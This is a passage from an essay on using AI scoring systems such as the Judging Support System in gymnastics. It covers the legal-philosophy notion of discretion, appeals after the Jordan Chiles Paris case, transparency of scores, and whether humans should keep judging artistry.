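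Artistry marks are hard to check, but that does not make them a matter of scorer's discretion. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) discusses three senses of discretion distinguished by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin: a decision may take judgment, nobody may be able to overturn it, or no standard may bind the person making it. In Dworkin's example, a boxing referee must award a round to the more aggressive fighter. This takes judgment, and the rules might also make the decision final, but a referee who chose a fighter for his shorts would still be breaking the rule. An artistry judge who rewards a gymnast for her nationality also violates the standard she is supposed to apply, even if nobody can prove it.

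A federation could give an AI either kind of role. Suppose the rule is that a straight body earns 0.6 and that the system's judgment is final. If a slow-motion replay shows that the system confused Mira with a gymnast who had walked past the camera, her score was wrong, though it may have to stand. Suppose instead the rule is that the somersault is worth whatever number the system produces. The replay is then irrelevant, because her score depends only on the system's output.

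Under the second rule, the AI would have constitutive authority over the *score* because the federation had said so. It would have no such authority over whether Mira's body was straight or her dancing expressive. Everyone in the arena could still judge those for themselves, and could call the rule stupid. As long as the rulebook asks for expressive dancing, a final AI score for artistry can be wrong, whether the standard is the response of good judges or the response the dancing deserves.

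In practice a sport could drift from the first rule to the second without anyone deciding to change it. Hart accepts that a game can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer regularly ignores the scoring rule and everybody goes along with it, they are playing a different game. Software makes this easier because its mistakes can be consistent. The federation points out that JSS applies the same standard from morning until late at night, but if it misreads a certain body shape, it will presumably repeat that mistake just as consistently. Coaches would learn to avoid the shape, and after a few years "straight" would in effect mean whatever the system scores as straight.

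### What athletes could reasonably demand

A final score gets its authority from a rule that athletes accept when they enter. But a gymnast who dislikes the world federation's rules can't easily switch to another federation, so her consent doesn't justify much by itself. It would justify more if she had a fair chance to challenge the score.

Watanabe uses the women's floor final at the Paris Olympics as an argument for AI. The American Jordan Chiles was fifth until her team queried her score, which raised it by 0.1 and moved her to third. The Romanian team objected that the query came four seconds after the one-minute deadline. The Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed, and the bronze went to Ana Barbosu. In January 2026 a Swiss court sent the case back because of new video evidence. Chiles was still waiting for a ruling in September, according to Field Level Media's *Jordan Chiles to resume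 competing, eyes 2028 Olympics* (2026).

An accurate system might have given Chiles the extra tenth of a point straight away, and the timing of her appeal would not have mattered. But the case also shows that an appeal can be decided entirely on procedure, since filing four seconds late has no bearing on how well she performed. AI might make such appeals rarer, but the federation would still need a rule for handling them.

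Someone other than JSS would also need to hear appeals. In 2019, officials could consult JSS as a second opinion when a team challenged the judges. If JSS gives the first opinion, running it again on the same recording will produce the same answer. A useful appeal would go to people who could see the video, the measured angle and its likely error, and could reject the reading. They probably couldn't tell 148 degrees from 150 by eye, but they could notice if the system had misidentified the element or lost track of a leg.

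Baseball has a sensible way to allow appeals and still reach a final decision. Under Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, the official scorer makes a preliminary judgment call during the game and has 24 hours afterwards to confirm or revise it. A gymnastics federation could treat AI scores similarly, though it might have to delay medal ceremonies.

Athletes could also ask to see the criteria well before a competition and the measurements soon after it. World Gymnastics already publishes some of its recognition criteria. In March 2026 it also tested a live display of each human judge's marks at a rhythmic gymnastics event, according to FrancsJeux's *A system tested for greater transparency in grades* (2026). If people can see what each judge gave, it is hard to justify hiding the angle for which Mira lost 0.2. Publishing the criteria would let coaches find problems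 like the curved back before a world championship, though it wouldn't make the criteria good. Hardy Fink, a veteran judging expert, returned from Rotterdam with a long list of concerns and suggested improvements, which he has sent to the federation, according to *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026).

For style, I think athletes should insist on a human panel. In *Watanabe* (2026), McCharles proposes roughly this, with computers measuring height, distance and angles, and people judging artistry and crowd appeal. Human judges aren't especially reliable on style. Allen, Fenton and Parry, in *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring*, cite research suggesting that a judge's experience can affect a gymnast's score. But gymnasts dance for human audiences, and new choreography may succeed by doing something that past marks would not have predicted.

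AI could still help the panel by predicting artistry marks and flagging those that differ widely from its predictions. FIG's instructions for aerobic gymnastics already have the head of the panel approach a judge whose execution or artistry mark is far out of line, and the judge may refuse to change it. A program's prediction could prompt the same kind of query. This might catch a judge who always marks down one country, while leaving a judge who has seen something original free to say so.

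### Performing for the machine

Gymnasts already perform for the judges and choose elements largely by what the Code of Points rewards, so their adapting to an AI isn't by itself a good objection to AI scoring. If the sport wants straight bodies and JSS makes everyone straighten theirs, the system is working as intended.

Athletes could adapt even further to a machine because its standard is so exact. A gymnast who knows that the line is at 150 degrees can train to reach 152 and put her remaining effort elsewhere. World Gymnastics plans to offer JSS data to national federations to help them develop athletes, and teams that practice most with the system would have an advantage. Elements that the system measures poorly might disappear from routines, even if audiences and judges love them.

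The risk is greater for artistry. If an AI trained on past panels gave the artistry mark, choreographers would have a reason to repeat whatever had scored well, as the story-writing models kept repeating one opening line. Audiences might even come to prefer those routines, as they might come to prefer glossy pictures. Kim Tanskanen, a Finnish coach quoted by Government Technology, thinks that removing all the subjectivity would take the fun out of the sport. That seems too pessimistic about angles, since measuring a hip angle more accurately wouldn't make a floor routine less fun to watch. But it seems right about the dancing, because if software marked it, Mira would have a reason to care what scores well and much less reason to care whether anyone in the arena enjoyed it.
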